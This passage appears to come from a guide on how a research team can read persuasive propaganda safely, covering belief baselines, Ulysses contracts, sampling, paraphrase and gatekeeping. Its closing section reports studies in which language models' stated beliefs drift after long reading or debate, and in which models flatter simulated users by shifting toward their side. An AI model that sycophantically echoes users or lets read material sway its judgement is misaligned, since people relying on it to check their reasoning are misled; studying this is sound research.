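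These figures also describe how a novice ought to respond, but real novices may respond quite differently. The content moderators in Phoenix were amateurs in history and ballistics, and some came to believe what they saw. A novice is safe only if they remember, after weeks of reading, that feeling convinced is very weak evidence that the material is true.

Critics doubt that the novice is entitled to as much confidence as Fantl allows. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that someone who can't assess the arguments against their view probably can't tell whether the evidence for it is representative either. The reviewer imagines a novice and an expert who both know something and then meet the same apparently flawless counterargument. The expert loses their knowledge, while the novice, who watches this happen, apparently keeps theirs. Ballantyne similarly imagines a thoughtful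 amateur who realizes, without much comfort, that they can keep their opinion only because they never did the work of becoming an expert.

Fantl (2024) replies that the amateur can just as reasonably think, "This argument would look good to me, wouldn't it? An expert could probably find the mistake." If the amateur learns that an expert has tried and failed to find it, that is new evidence, and the amateur may lose their knowledge too.

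Both critics think an amateur's real protection is knowing what the experts believe. Someone who can't fault a tobacco company's article can still rely on the medical consensus that smoking causes cancer. This is good advice where there is an independent consensus. In the plant case, the people who know most about the plant's safety may work for the regulator being accused. The team would do better to ask for an opinion on the statistics from an epidemiologist with no connection to the regulator or the movement.

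The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar case for amateur caution in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), drawing on his own experience. A friend had complained that too few people have the basic skill of accepting the conclusion of a valid argument. Alexander at first agreed, then decided it would be a terrible idea for more people to do this. In his youth he had read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones about ancient history, and that he should keep his original opinion however convincing the next book was.

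In the calculation above, this means setting the novice's two percentages equal, which leaves the credence at 0.10. The policy is sensible for someone who reads about the Bronze Age for pleasure and can leave the subject to historians. A research team can't adopt it for everyone, because then nobody would find out if the movement was right. Alexander himself is glad that some people take strange arguments seriously. He thinks they are more likely to end up believing nonsense, but are also the ones who notice when something everybody accepts is wrong.

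The best reader depends on the task. A novice can record which tactics a message uses, as long as they give no weight to their own opinion of its claims. Factual arguments should go to someone who can find the mistakes in them. Expertise in propaganda is not enough for this, because a scholar of rhetoric may know exactly how a message persuades its readers and still be unable to check a death rate it cites.

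### The Catholic Church's reading licences

The Catholic Church had to make such choices for centuries. From the mid-sixteenth century it published the Index, a list of books Catholics were forbidden to read, but it also issued licences to people with a good reason to read them. In *Forbidden Knowledge* (2020), the historian Hannah Marcus describes how this worked for medical books in Italy. The Church had banned many of these books because Protestants wrote them, including Leonhart Fuchs, a Lutheran who wrote important works on medicinal plants. Physicians argued that the books were useful, and the authorities gave many physicians permission to read them.

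A Church licence to read banned books usually applied to a named person and often lasted a fixed period, such as three years, before the holder had to reapply. It might list particular books, and many licences excluded certain authors, including Machiavelli. The Church also tried to make some books safe for wider use by having scholars delete the objectionable passages. Few churchmen knew enough medicine to do this well, so the Church relied on physicians, who wanted to use the books themselves. By the seventeenth century, many banned medical books were back on Italian library shelves.

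The system long outlasted these arguments. The Church's 1917 code of canon law still required licence holders to keep prohibited books out of other people's hands. Under the code, no licence, whoever had granted it, allowed holders to read a book that put them personally in immediate spiritual danger. The Index lost its legal force in 1966.

A research team could usefully copy several of these terms: a named reader, a stated purpose, an expiry date, secure storage, and a rule that permission doesn't override a reader's own reasons for refusing. It should be more careful than the 1917 code about exempting senior people. The code exempted cardinals and bishops from the ban if they took precautions, but seniority is not evidence that a person is hard to persuade.

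The team also can't copy the Church's measure of success. The Church was sure the doctrines it was protecting were true, so it counted a licensed reader who came to agree with a heretic as a failure. In the plant case, a reader who comes to agree with the movement may be right.

### Counting the cost of each reader

Once the team knows which questions need the originals, it has to decide how many people should read them. Suppose it measures benefits and losses in units, each worth about a day of its work. Reading all 400 messages is worth 40 units more than reading a sample. Each person who takes part in the full reading has a 3 per cent chance of a lasting, unfounded change of belief, which would mean a loss of 200 units in spoiled work and harm to the reader. The expected loss is 0.03 × 200, or 6 units per reader.

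With four readers, the downside is 24 units, so the full reading is worth doing and leaves a net gain of 16. The downside rises to 48 units with eight readers, which would leave the team with a net loss of 8. The team can justify at most six readers with these numbers.

The 3 per cent includes only unfounded changes of mind. Well-founded changes are benefits and belong in the 40 units, because a team that counted them as losses would give up other benefits to avoid discoveries.

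The answer depends heavily on the 3 per cent rate, which is a guess. The table shows the expected loss for several rates, including the very low and very high ones that the Phoenix interviews could support.

| Chance of an unfounded change, per reader | Cost of one reader | Cost of four | Cost of eight | Most readers worth having, out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 8 |
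| 1% | 2 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 3% | 6 | 24 | 48 | 6 |
| 6% | 12 | 48 | 96 | 3 |
| 17% | 34 | 136 | 272 | 1 |

The decision changes when the chance rises above 5 per cent with four readers, or above 2.5 per cent with eight. An estimate of 3 per cent that could easily be 2 or 6 is therefore too uncertain to settle either case. The table still shows that a small group of readers remains worthwhile over a wider range of rates than a large one.

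The calculation also assumes that each reader runs the same risk however much they read, which may be wrong. If the risk is proportional to the number of messages, eight people reading 50 each would each run half the risk of four people reading 100 each, and the total would be 24 units either way. If most of the danger comes from long immersion, sharing the work among more people would be safer. If the first few messages do most of the damage, using as few readers as possible would be better.

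The arithmetic alone always favours a single reader, provided that one person can do all the work equally well. But if that reader were misled, they could misreport the originals without anyone noticing, because nobody else would have seen them. A second reader is worth 6 units if they have a reasonable chance of catching such a mistake.

The totals also don't show how the benefits and harms are distributed. The team and its client get most of the 40 units of benefit, while much of the 200 units of harm may fall on one person, who could lose friends or a career over a belief they would never otherwise have held. A favourable total is a reason to ask for volunteers, and each of them should see the estimate and its uncertainty before agreeing.

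## Recording beliefs and fixing rules before reading

Volunteer readers can settle some things before they open the first message, while they and their colleagues still agree about what going wrong would look like. The best-known model is in Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*. The Sirens' song makes sailors abandon their voyage and waste away. Ulysses wants to hear it and survive, so he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. The song is more like propaganda than a drug because, as *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* points out, it offers enlightenment as well as pleasure.

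Ulysses's device has three parts. The first is a forecast. The sorceress Circe has told him what the song does, so he knows he will want to go to the island and that he will be wrong. The second is the rope, which restricts what he can do but not what he hears or thinks. The third is a crew who cannot hear the song, so they still hold the opinion Ulysses held when he ordered them to tie him up. If they had listened too, they would have untied him.

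### Trusting a later opinion

Ulysses expects to hold an opinion that he now rejects, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can do that. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a principle he calls Reflection:

P(A | my later credence in A is x) = x

In words, supposing that I will later believe A to degree x, I should believe A to degree x now. Someone who follows this principle treats their later self as an expert, so their present credence should equal the average of the credences they might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a reader on the plant team thinks the messages have a 20 per cent chance of raising her credence to 0.40 and an 80 per cent chance of lowering it to 0.025. The average is (0.2 × 0.40) + (0.8 × 0.025) = 0.10, which is her present credence. If she were sure of finishing at 0.40, Reflection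 would require her to move to 0.40 today, without reading anything.

People who expect good evidence to change their confidence in a belief should often adjust it now. Van Fraassen imagines a weather forecaster who says on the evening news that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, although his methods guarantee that the morning update will be below 20 per cent whatever happens overnight. His evening forecast is clearly flawed. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) discusses a scientist at a small university who believes she has made a breakthrough, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs within three months, with good reason. Briggs argues that if she expects sound evidence against her hypothesis, she should lower her confidence now.

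The Reflection principle seems to fail when someone can foresee that something will persuade them whether or not it is true. Briggs reports an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which an invented drug called LSQ makes people 99 per cent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take LSQ knows what they will soon believe, so under Reflection they should believe it already. That is absurd, because the drug has this effect on people who can't fly. The film about the dam works in the same way, so a viewer who knows how it will change their beliefs has no reason to change them in advance.

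Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, gives an example that doesn't involve a drug. Persi has no idea how a coin will land, but he is so persuasive that anyone who asks him will believe his answer. Maher suggests that to regard a future change of belief as learning is to satisfy Reflection about it. The plant team can therefore ask each reader beforehand, "Supposing you finish at 0.40, how likely is it that the claim is true?" A reader who answers 0.40 expects to learn something about the regulator, while one who answers 0.10 expects only to be swayed. Most answers will probably fall in between, and they are worth recording because the team may later have to decide how far to discount a changed opinion.

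Van Fraassen's original argument for Reflection was that anyone who violates it can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. Maher illustrates this with a drinker. While sober, you are sure that you can't drive safely after ten drinks, and that after ten drinks you would think you could. There is an even chance that you will have ten drinks tonight. A bookmaker offers you a bet that pays 2 if you get drunk and can't drive safely, costs 2 if you get drunk and can, and costs 1 if you don't get drunk. While sober, you value the bet at (0.5 × 2) − (0.5 × 1) = 0.5, so you take it. If you do get drunk, he offers a second bet, which pays 1 if you can drive safely and costs 3 if you can't. You now think you can, so you take that bet too. You lose 1 overall whether you stay sober, get drunk and can drive safely, or get drunk and can't.

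Maher replies that a sober person who foresees the second bet will refuse the first. Violating Reflection is therefore not irrational in itself, and by 1995 van Fraassen no longer relied on the betting argument. But the drinker can avoid the loss only by acting while still sober.

### Van Fraassen's two defences

Van Fraassen still thought Reflection was correct, and offered two replies to cases like Ulysses'. One is that some later states are too disabled to count as having an opinion. People who talk in their sleep, or repeat what a hypnotist has planted in them, are not saying what they think, so Reflection doesn't apply to them. He admits that these cases lead by degrees to less clear ones. It is harder to say whether a diner who feels fit to drive after an aperitif, a bottle or two of wine and a brandy is expressing a genuine opinion.

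Van Fraassen's other reply appeals to integrity. In one example, scientists discover that a dietary deficiency causes materialism, roughly the view that everything is physical. One of them, who is not a materialist, learns that his own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks he should say that, having been warned, he will take care to "change my mind about materialism only for good reasons", rather than predict his own conversion. Our future opinions are partly up to us. Van Fraassen compares the scientist to people whose chilblains hurt before rain. If the chilblains get worse, they wait for more pain before they predict rain. The scientist can similarly notice a growing sympathy for materialism without treating it as his considered view.

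A reader of propaganda can do this too, by expecting the messages to start sounding right and asking for more evidence before changing their mind. But this works only while the reader's ability to check claims is intact. Van Fraassen also considers a deficiency that damages this ability. He says the scientist should first repeat his promise, but if the damage is bad enough, the scientist will be at the mercy of impulses he himself considers irrational. He will then have no real opinion, so the first defence applies.

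Together, the two replies may well succeed in defending Reflection, but they do little to protect a reader. A convert whose standards of evidence have shifted may feel no impulses she considers irrational, and will sincerely believe she has kept the promise.

Another of Briggs's examples is closer to her situation. An agnostic is thinking of enrolling at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists, who hold roughly that people can choose what to believe. The agnostic is 90 per cent sure that studying there would make them a theist. Briggs says the agnostic could regard the university as a trap, an education, or some of each. The agnostic has to follow Reflection only if they are certain that they will respond rationally to accurate evidence. The plant reader can't be certain of that before she starts, and afterwards she is in a poor position to judge whether her reading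 was a trap or an education.

The scientist's promise is therefore worth making, but someone else has to check whether the reader has kept it. Some readers may feel that agreeing to this means admitting they have a weak character. Maher's reply to van Fraassen answers this worry well. People who say that they would be foolish to decide to marry someone are saying only that they don't now endorse a decision they might make later, not that they break their promises.

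### The plant team's record and rules

Before reading, each member of the plant team writes a baseline record, which is a dated statement of their credences, their reasons and what would change their mind. One reader's record might include these invented entries:

| Claim | Credence | Main reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator hid at least one death at the plant | 0.10 | Regulators sometimes conceal things, but no bereaved family has come forward | A death certificate that the registry confirms would take me above 0.60 |
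| The regulator held back reports of faults | 0.35 | It has ignored two requests for its inspection reports | A complete list of inspections |
| Official inspection reports are usually accurate | 0.85 | Past audits found few errors | A new audit that found many |

The last row is included because a reader's trust in the sources that could correct her may change before her view of the main claim does. The reader should also list things that should not change her mind, such as the number of messages or how angry their authors are.

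The record is useful only if the team compares it with what the reader thinks later. In the plant case, a shift of more than 0.20 from the baseline triggers a review by people who have not read the messages. The team has to measure each shift from the original figure, because a reader who goes from 0.10 to 0.25 and then to 0.40 never moves more than 0.15 at a time but ends up 0.30 from where she began.

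This trigger misses two kinds of change. A claim can rise from 0.01 to 0.20 without setting it off, although the odds have grown about 25 times, from 1:99 to 1:4. And a reader who starts at 0.10 can't fall by more than 0.10, so the trigger will miss such a reader if the messages repel them, as the church in Burkina Faso repelled the ethnologist who studied it. The team can fix both problems by also reviewing any fourfold change in the odds. From a baseline of 0.10, that means a rise above about 0.31 or a fall below about 0.03.

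For 14 days after a reader finishes the messages, the team also bars her from publishing anything about the plant claim, giving money to the movement, joining it or recruiting for it. She can still believe what she likes, argue with the person who holds her record and keep looking for evidence. If her shift in belief triggers a review, the ban continues until the review ends, for at most another 14 days.

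Another of Maher's examples helps show when such a bar is worthwhile. Suppose that Persi's answers are right 90 per cent of the time, and that a bet on the coin wins $1 or loses $2. After talking to him you will be certain, though you shouldn't be, and you will bet. Your expected return is still (0.9 × $1) − (0.1 × $2) = $0.70, so it is better to talk to him and stay free to bet. If he were right only 60 per cent of the time, the return would be (0.6 × $1) − (0.4 × $2) = −$0.20, and it would be better to leave your wallet with a friend first. You would break even if he were right two-thirds of the time. A bar makes sense when a mistake would do much more harm than a delay, as it would if the team publicly accused named officials of hiding deaths. It makes much less sense for acts that are easy to undo.

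The 14 days is a guess, since nobody seems to have measured how quickly unfounded persuasion wears off. It would have been far too short for the commenter who spent months in an altered state after passing transcripts between AI models. But it does give other people time to look at the evidence before the reader does something she can't take back.

Finally, each record needs a named holder, a colleague who will not read the messages. The holder keeps the only copy, asks the reader for new figures on agreed dates, decides what the rules mean and can block the team's publications. The holder has much less power over what the reader does with her own money and free time, so the rules against donating and joining are in effect promises. If she breaks one, the most the team can do is take her off the project.

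### How well such rules hold

Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, depositing a dated plan before they see the data. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled checks on 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. An estimated 29 to 37 per cent had changed at least one primary outcome, the main thing the study was meant to measure. For secondary outcomes, the estimate was 50 to 75 per cent. These figures include changes that the researchers declared, so the rate of undisclosed changes may be lower.

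Undisclosed changes are common in some fields. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* examined 100 preregistered meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. Every one departed from its plan. The median number of departures was nine, and the median number of undisclosed departures was eight. The plant team should expect at least as much trouble keeping to its plan and disclosing changes, because its material is designed to convert readers and, as far as anyone knows, the material in those meta-analyses was not.

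One reason is that the plans were incomplete. The median plan covered only 13 of the 23 decisions the researchers had to make. Another is that few people check articles against their plans. *The Uptake of Preregistration* cites a study of 201 preregistered articles in the PLOS journals, in which only 18 per cent of reviewers or editors mentioned the plan and 10 per cent discussed how it related to the finished article. Reminding reviewers may not be enough, since a trial that sent them information about the registration found no effect on discrepancies. Someone therefore has to be assigned to compare the old figures with the new ones.

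Researchers may also keep quiet because admitting a change can count against them. In a survey of psychologists, *Registered report*, 45 per cent of those who had never preregistered a study worried that departing from a plan would damage the study's credibility, and 17 per cent of those who had preregistered said they had run into this problem. Yet according to *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, a departure often improves a study, provided that the researchers report it. A reader on the plant team who expects to be treated as a victim of manipulation for saying 0.40 may say 0.28 instead.

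Writing a plan down doesn't necessarily make the conclusions better. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not. The preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. The strongest case for a baseline record is that it lets an outsider see that something has changed.

In psychiatry, a person with an illness such as bipolar disorder can use a Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, to ask in advance for compulsory treatment during a future crisis, even if they refuse it at the time. The person and a member of the treatment team both sign, and the person can't revoke the document in the circumstances it was written for, according to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*. Dutch law has provided for these contracts since 2008, but few patients complete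 one, and doctors rarely give compulsory care based on one.

Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven Dutch patients who had a self-binding contract, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most of the problems they described were practical. One patient's contract allowed for "a bit of excitement", and the patient found it hard to say where that ended and illness began. Another patient's sister rang to report a relapse. The staff had seen the patient the day before and thought nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right. Staff on one ward took a week to learn that a patient had asked in her contract for immediate medication.

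The legal process can also move more slowly than the illness. A nurse practitioner described a case where everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start, but the authorization did not come within the three days it was supposed to take. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, report that people have called the current law a "bureaucratic monster". This is a reason for the plant team to let the holder impose a pause alone and on the same day.

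The best figures come from Washington State and cover advance directives, a broader group of documents that record a patient's wishes but don't necessarily bind the patient. *Consistency of Psychiatric Crisis Care With Advance Directive Instructions* (2007) followed 106 people who had completed one. The researchers gave them wallet cards and identification tags, flagged their electronic records and trained staff to find the documents. Even so, someone consulted the directive in only 20 per cent of 450 crises. When someone did, the patient's care matched about two-thirds of the relevant instructions.

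Involving a particular person seems to make a large difference. Srebnik and Russo (2008), in *Use of Psychiatric Advance Directives During Psychiatric Crisis Events*, found that directives were ten times more likely to be consulted when a surrogate, someone appointed to decide for the patient, took part in the crisis. Care also followed the instructions more closely when a surrogate had read them, by about 21 percentage points after allowing for the patient's history of court-ordered treatment. Surrogates may not account for all of these differences, since patients with an active surrogate may have been better organized or had better relations with their doctors. But this is the best evidence there is for giving each record a named holder. The study also suggests that holders shouldn't wait to be called, since staff followed instructions to contact a surrogate in only 60 per cent of the crises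 where they applied.

### What the rules miss, and whom they may wrong

The plant team has only a vague idea of how the messages might change a reader's beliefs, and its record covers just the beliefs that someone thought to list. A reader might finish the messages still assigning a probability of 0.10 to the claim about hidden deaths, but newly convinced that all regulators are corrupt, or that her own employer is. A few general questions about whom she trusts would catch some of these changes, though not all.

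A converted reader can also reinterpret the rules without feeling dishonest. She might go to the movement's meetings and call it fieldwork, or send a friend the ten best messages and tell herself that this isn't publishing. If her record says that a confirmed death certificate would change her mind, she might now accept a photocopy confirmed by the movement's lawyer. The holder therefore has to decide what the rules mean, and the record should say who must confirm the evidence. Neither precaution helps if she lies about her credence, because the trigger depends on the number she reports.

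A record might also make a reader too hard to persuade. After signing an estimate of 0.10, she may feel obliged to defend it, or may stay near it as people's guesses about Africa stayed near the number on the wheel. If the estimate was wrong, the record then makes the mistake harder to correct. The team can reduce this risk by letting readers give a range, such as 0.05 to 0.20, and by having the holder seal the record so that readers make later estimates without looking at their first.

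The hardest objection is that the later self may be right. Critics of Ulysses contracts complain that the contracts make no allowance for a change of mind. The people van Melle and colleagues interviewed did not share this worry, but they had all chosen to use the contracts or work with them. However, in a survey the researchers cite, 82 per cent of 565 people with bipolar disorder who explained their views favoured the contracts, mostly because they knew their thinking became distorted in a crisis.

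A reader of propaganda has stronger grounds than these patients to object to being held to an earlier decision. The patients expect to recover and be glad that somebody overruled them, but a reader who has discovered a real concealment will keep believing in it, and should. According to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, the main concern about the contracts is how to be certain that a patient's capacity to decide is impaired when doctors enforce one. A converted reader would probably pass any test of that capacity, so the team would be restraining a competent adult on instructions she gave when she knew less.

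That is tolerable only because the rules restrict the reader so little. They don't govern her beliefs, they expire within four weeks, and they rule out a few acts that she agreed to give up. They also need an exception for emergencies. If a message contains a credible report that the plant is poisoning people now, the reader must be able to give it to the holder that day, and the holder must immediately send it to someone who can check it, whatever either of them thinks about her state of mind.

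## Limiting contact with the material

A ban on publishing or donating restrains a reader after the messages have affected her. A team can also try to reduce that effect by limiting her contact with the messages. People call this isolation, but the term covers four separate measures, which block different things and have different drawbacks for the study.

| Measure | What it should block | What it costs the study |
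|---|---|---|
| Fewer people see the material | Several members changing at once and encouraging one another | Few people can spot a mistake or a slanted selection |
| Each person sees less of it | Repetition, and the gradual build-up of a story | Rare techniques, single important facts and evidence that adds up |
| They see it in an altered form | Style, tone and the author's chosen order | Knowledge of how the original works, plus any errors the alteration adds |
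| They have no contact with its authors | Flattery, friendship and personal pressure | Answers to questions, and documents that only the authors hold |

A team can use these limits in any combination. The plant team could let two people read all 400 messages in full but forbid them to meet anyone from the movement, or it could give all eight a paraphrase.

Limiting the number of readers is mostly a matter of keeping good records. Conjecture, an AI company, published the policy it uses to stop dangerous research ideas from leaking. Each secret project has a written list of the people who know about it, and one coordinator knows every secret. The company reasons that if each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all its secrets, the chance that all 30 do is only 21 per cent. It also accepts that secrecy hinders research, because researchers work better when they can ask many people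 about their ideas. The plant team can keep a similar list, but unlike Conjecture's coordinator, the person who keeps it should read none of the messages, because someone who can be trusted with every secret may still be easy to persuade.

A team that works mainly from documents loses little by avoiding the authors. If it needs a record that the movement holds, a colleague who isn't judging the claim can request it in writing and pass it on without the covering letter. Letters work badly for witnesses, because a bereaved family may not answer and an interviewer who can't ask a second question will miss a lot. Someone has to meet witnesses in person, preferably someone who isn't also reading the messages.

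### Reading a sample

Suppose the team draws 80 of the 400 messages at random, and 20 of the 400 use a certain technique, such as shaming the reader. The team misses the technique only if all 20 are among the 320 messages it leaves unread. The chance that the first is unread is 320/400. If it is, 319 of the other 399 messages are unread, so the chance for the second is 319/399, and so on:

(320/400) × (319/399) × … × (301/381) ≈ 0.01

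If only four messages use the technique, there are only four fractions to multiply, and the team has about a 41 per cent chance of missing it. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the team would have to read 211 messages, more than half the collection.

Whether a 41 per cent chance of missing a technique is acceptable depends on the research question. A report on how the movement usually persuades people can leave out a technique that appears in one message in a hundred. But if a single message quotes a genuine record of a death, the sample has an 80 per cent chance of missing it, and that message may matter more than the other 399. The team should therefore also run a computer search of the whole collection for names, dates and reference numbers, and send the results to someone who can check them against official records. The search will miss documents that appear only as photographs, unless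 the software can read images.

Random sampling also breaks up any story that runs through the messages. That protects the reader, but it keeps the team from studying the story. The team could instead divide the collection into 40 runs of ten consecutive messages and read eight of them. This keeps some of the sequence, but makes it easier to miss a technique that the movement used only for a short time. If the 20 shaming messages fill exactly two of the runs, the chance of missing them all rises from 1 per cent to about 64 per cent.

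Dividing the messages among several readers can hide how strong the evidence is as a whole. Suppose that five messages each contain a different witness's account, and that each account is twice as likely to turn up if the regulator hid a death as if it did not. A reader who starts at 0.10, or odds of 1:9, and sees one account should move to 2:9, or about 0.18. A reader who sees all five should double the odds five times, to 32:9, or about 0.78. If five people read one account each, each will correctly report 0.18, and averaging their reports will still give 0.18. Somebody has to combine the accounts and check that they are independent, since five retellings of one witness's story provide little more evidence than one.

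### Excerpts, paraphrases, maps and counts

Researchers can alter the material to try to remove its style while keeping its content. The mildest version is to watch violent videos in a small window or with the sound off. Winter (2019) passes on this advice in *Researching Jihadist Propaganda* from a counsellor he consulted. It is meant to reduce distress and may not prevent a change in belief.

A stronger measure is to cut the material into excerpts and shuffle them. An experiment on language models provides some evidence that order and surroundings matter. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave models short feeds of truthful social media posts about real news events. Together, the posts suggested a rumour that none of them established. In one case, posts about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned hostages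 and a count of 13 people, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages. Deleting the most influential post from a feed weakened belief in the rumour more than deleting a random one. But adding that post to an ordinary news feed did not consistently strengthen belief. Much of its effect therefore depended on the posts around it.

Other evidence suggests that excerpts are not reliably safe. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models political questions, gave them long political texts to read and then asked again. Blanking out the sentences most relevant to each question did not consistently reduce the change in answers. They conclude that the effect comes more from the framing of the whole text than from particular sentences, but one of their results fits this poorly. The model Grok 4 changed 90 per cent of its answers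 after reading conservative texts without the 200 most relevant sentences, and also changed 90 per cent after reading only the 50 most relevant sentences, joined together. At least for that model, neither way of cutting the text prevented the change.

Neutral paraphrase has a different problem because it may make a claim easier to accept. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had a model rewrite ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. In the first study, the model only swapped emotive words for milder ones, such as "criticism" for "attack", and the 176 Republican readers trusted the new headlines no more than the originals. In the second, the model could rephrase whole sentences in a style meant to suit conservatives. The 348 readers, about half of them conservative, rated these headlines 0.27 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale and were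 0.19 points more open to considering the writer's view.

These effects are small, and a research team would aim for neutral wording, not wording that suits one audience. Still, readers take angry language as a warning to be careful, and a calm version of the same claim removes that warning. Paraphrase can also alter the claim itself. Feroz and Kunst told the model not to add or remove facts, but people who compared the versions judged that a factual claim had changed 24.0 per cent of the time in the first study and 38.1 per cent in the second. A team also can't rely on a model to tell it whether a paraphrase is safe. Six models playing the Republican readers all predicted that the word swaps would work.

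An argument map is a diagram that puts each claim in a box and draws arrows from reasons to the conclusions they support. Its main advantage is exposing missing steps. One message from a plant might say that a valve failed on 3 March, and the next that a worker died on 9 March. Someone who reads them together may assume that the valve failure killed the worker. Whoever draws the map has to write "the valve failure caused the death" in its own box, and can then see that no arrow leads to it.

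Hu and colleagues tested a similar check on models. For each feed, a program looked for a single post that would establish the claim if the post were accurate. Telling the models what the program had found made their decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate. However, the program found such a post in only 38.8 per cent of the feeds about claims that were not rumours, so a team that used this check alone would reject many sound claims. A map can combine several messages, but its author may repair a bad argument without noticing, or leave out a good one.

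Having a computer count the techniques involves the least contact with the material. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) uses a list of 25 techniques in six groups, including attacks on reputation, distraction and manipulative wording. A program could in principle report how many of the 400 messages use each one, without anyone reading them, but programs make many mistakes with lists this detailed. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a classifier for 23 techniques in nine languages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds, was 23.7 out of 100 when every technique counted equally and 41.8 when common techniques counted for more.

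Broader categories seem to work better. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) used only six techniques and found automatic detection reliable for five of them. General-purpose language models may be no better than specialised classifiers. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such models labelled too much text as propaganda. Even a perfect count of techniques would show only that 90 messages used shame, not why the shame worked or whether anyone had died.

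If the material's force comes from reading it whole, all these versions will lose it. That matters more for studying how the movement wins people over than for answering the question about the regulator, provided that somebody assembles the evidence. Recruits read complete messages in order, and shuffled paraphrases can't reproduce that experience. At least two people should therefore read some of the originals in sequence. If they finish at 0.40 while colleagues working from a map stay at 0.12, either the map has left something out or the originals persuade by something other than their arguments. The team can then look for the missing evidence.

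### The gatekeeper problem

Every measure so far gives somebody the power to decide what everyone else sees. Winter described how this affected research on jihadist propaganda. Until mid-2015, groups such as Islamic State published on Twitter and similar sites, where almost anyone could find their material. After the sites began removing them, the groups moved to the messaging app Telegram, and later into private channels that newcomers could enter only with help. Other academics, journalists and officials then had to depend on what the few researchers already inside chose to describe.

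Winter describes a "gatekeeper effect", in which a few people filter out what they think is unimportant and concentrate too much on the rest. This can happen without bad faith, through many small decisions that seem trivial at the time. For example, a researcher who shows colleagues only the most alarming videos may leave them thinking that all of the output is alarming.

The plant team would be creating this problem on purpose by having its readers choose which messages the rest of the team sees. Suppose that 40 of the 400 messages (10 per cent) make a checkable claim. The readers pass on 20 messages, and because checkable claims are interesting, 15 of the 20 contain one. Their colleagues will think that three-quarters of the movement's messages make checkable claims. A reader who has begun to sympathise with the movement could skew the selection in this way while trying to be helpful, and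 a reader who dislikes the movement could skew it by passing on only the threats.

Winter's remedies are peer review, collaboration and archives that let more researchers see the originals. He found it useful to compare his results with other people's, even when they disagreed. He and two others had found that Islamic State was producing less propaganda, but another researcher, Ali Fisher, denied any decline. The disagreement prompted Winter to think about how to explain his archiving and coding methods more clearly. But archives increase the number of readers, which the plant team wants to avoid. Jihadology, the archive he recommends, was criticized in 2018 for making propaganda too easy to get, and began to require registration.

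A team can keep most of the protection by restricting routine access while leaving the originals open to inspection. The team should see examples drawn at random rather than picked by a reader. Readers can add messages they think are important if they label them as their own choices. They should also log what they left out and why, and a second person should be able to open any original to check a disputed description.

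### Language models as readers

A language model is an attractive filter because it can read all 400 messages in minutes and won't join the movement. But Geng and colleagues found that a model's answers can also shift as it reads.

The reading test used 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. Each model chose whether to support or oppose a statement, read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, and chose again. Half of the 14 topics leaned conservative and half progressive. In a separate test, the models researched the topics on the web themselves. The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs that changed.

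| Model | After reading in depth | After web research |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 |

After in-depth reading, the answers generally moved towards the politics of the text. Longer reading generally produced larger shifts with conservative texts, while any shift with progressive texts tended to come early and then level off. Geng and colleagues suggest that research had less effect than in-depth reading because the research programs collect short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

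These figures need some care because all six models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them. A model may also give a different answer when asked the same question twice, even with no new material in between, so some of the smaller percentages may be partly noise. A changed answer matters to a team using the model as a filter, whether or not it reflects a changed belief in the human sense.

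Conversation can shift a model too. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated beliefs, and 72.7 per cent when the other model used a particular persuasion technique. The reading test used different questions, so this doesn't prove that talking has more effect than reading. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested ten models in five-turn conversations with simulated users, some of whom argued for or against a claim. When these users asked directly for the model's opinion, it moved towards their side in 51.0 per cent of conversations. If a researcher is starting to believe the plant messages and talks them over with a model to check her judgement, the model may therefore agree with her.

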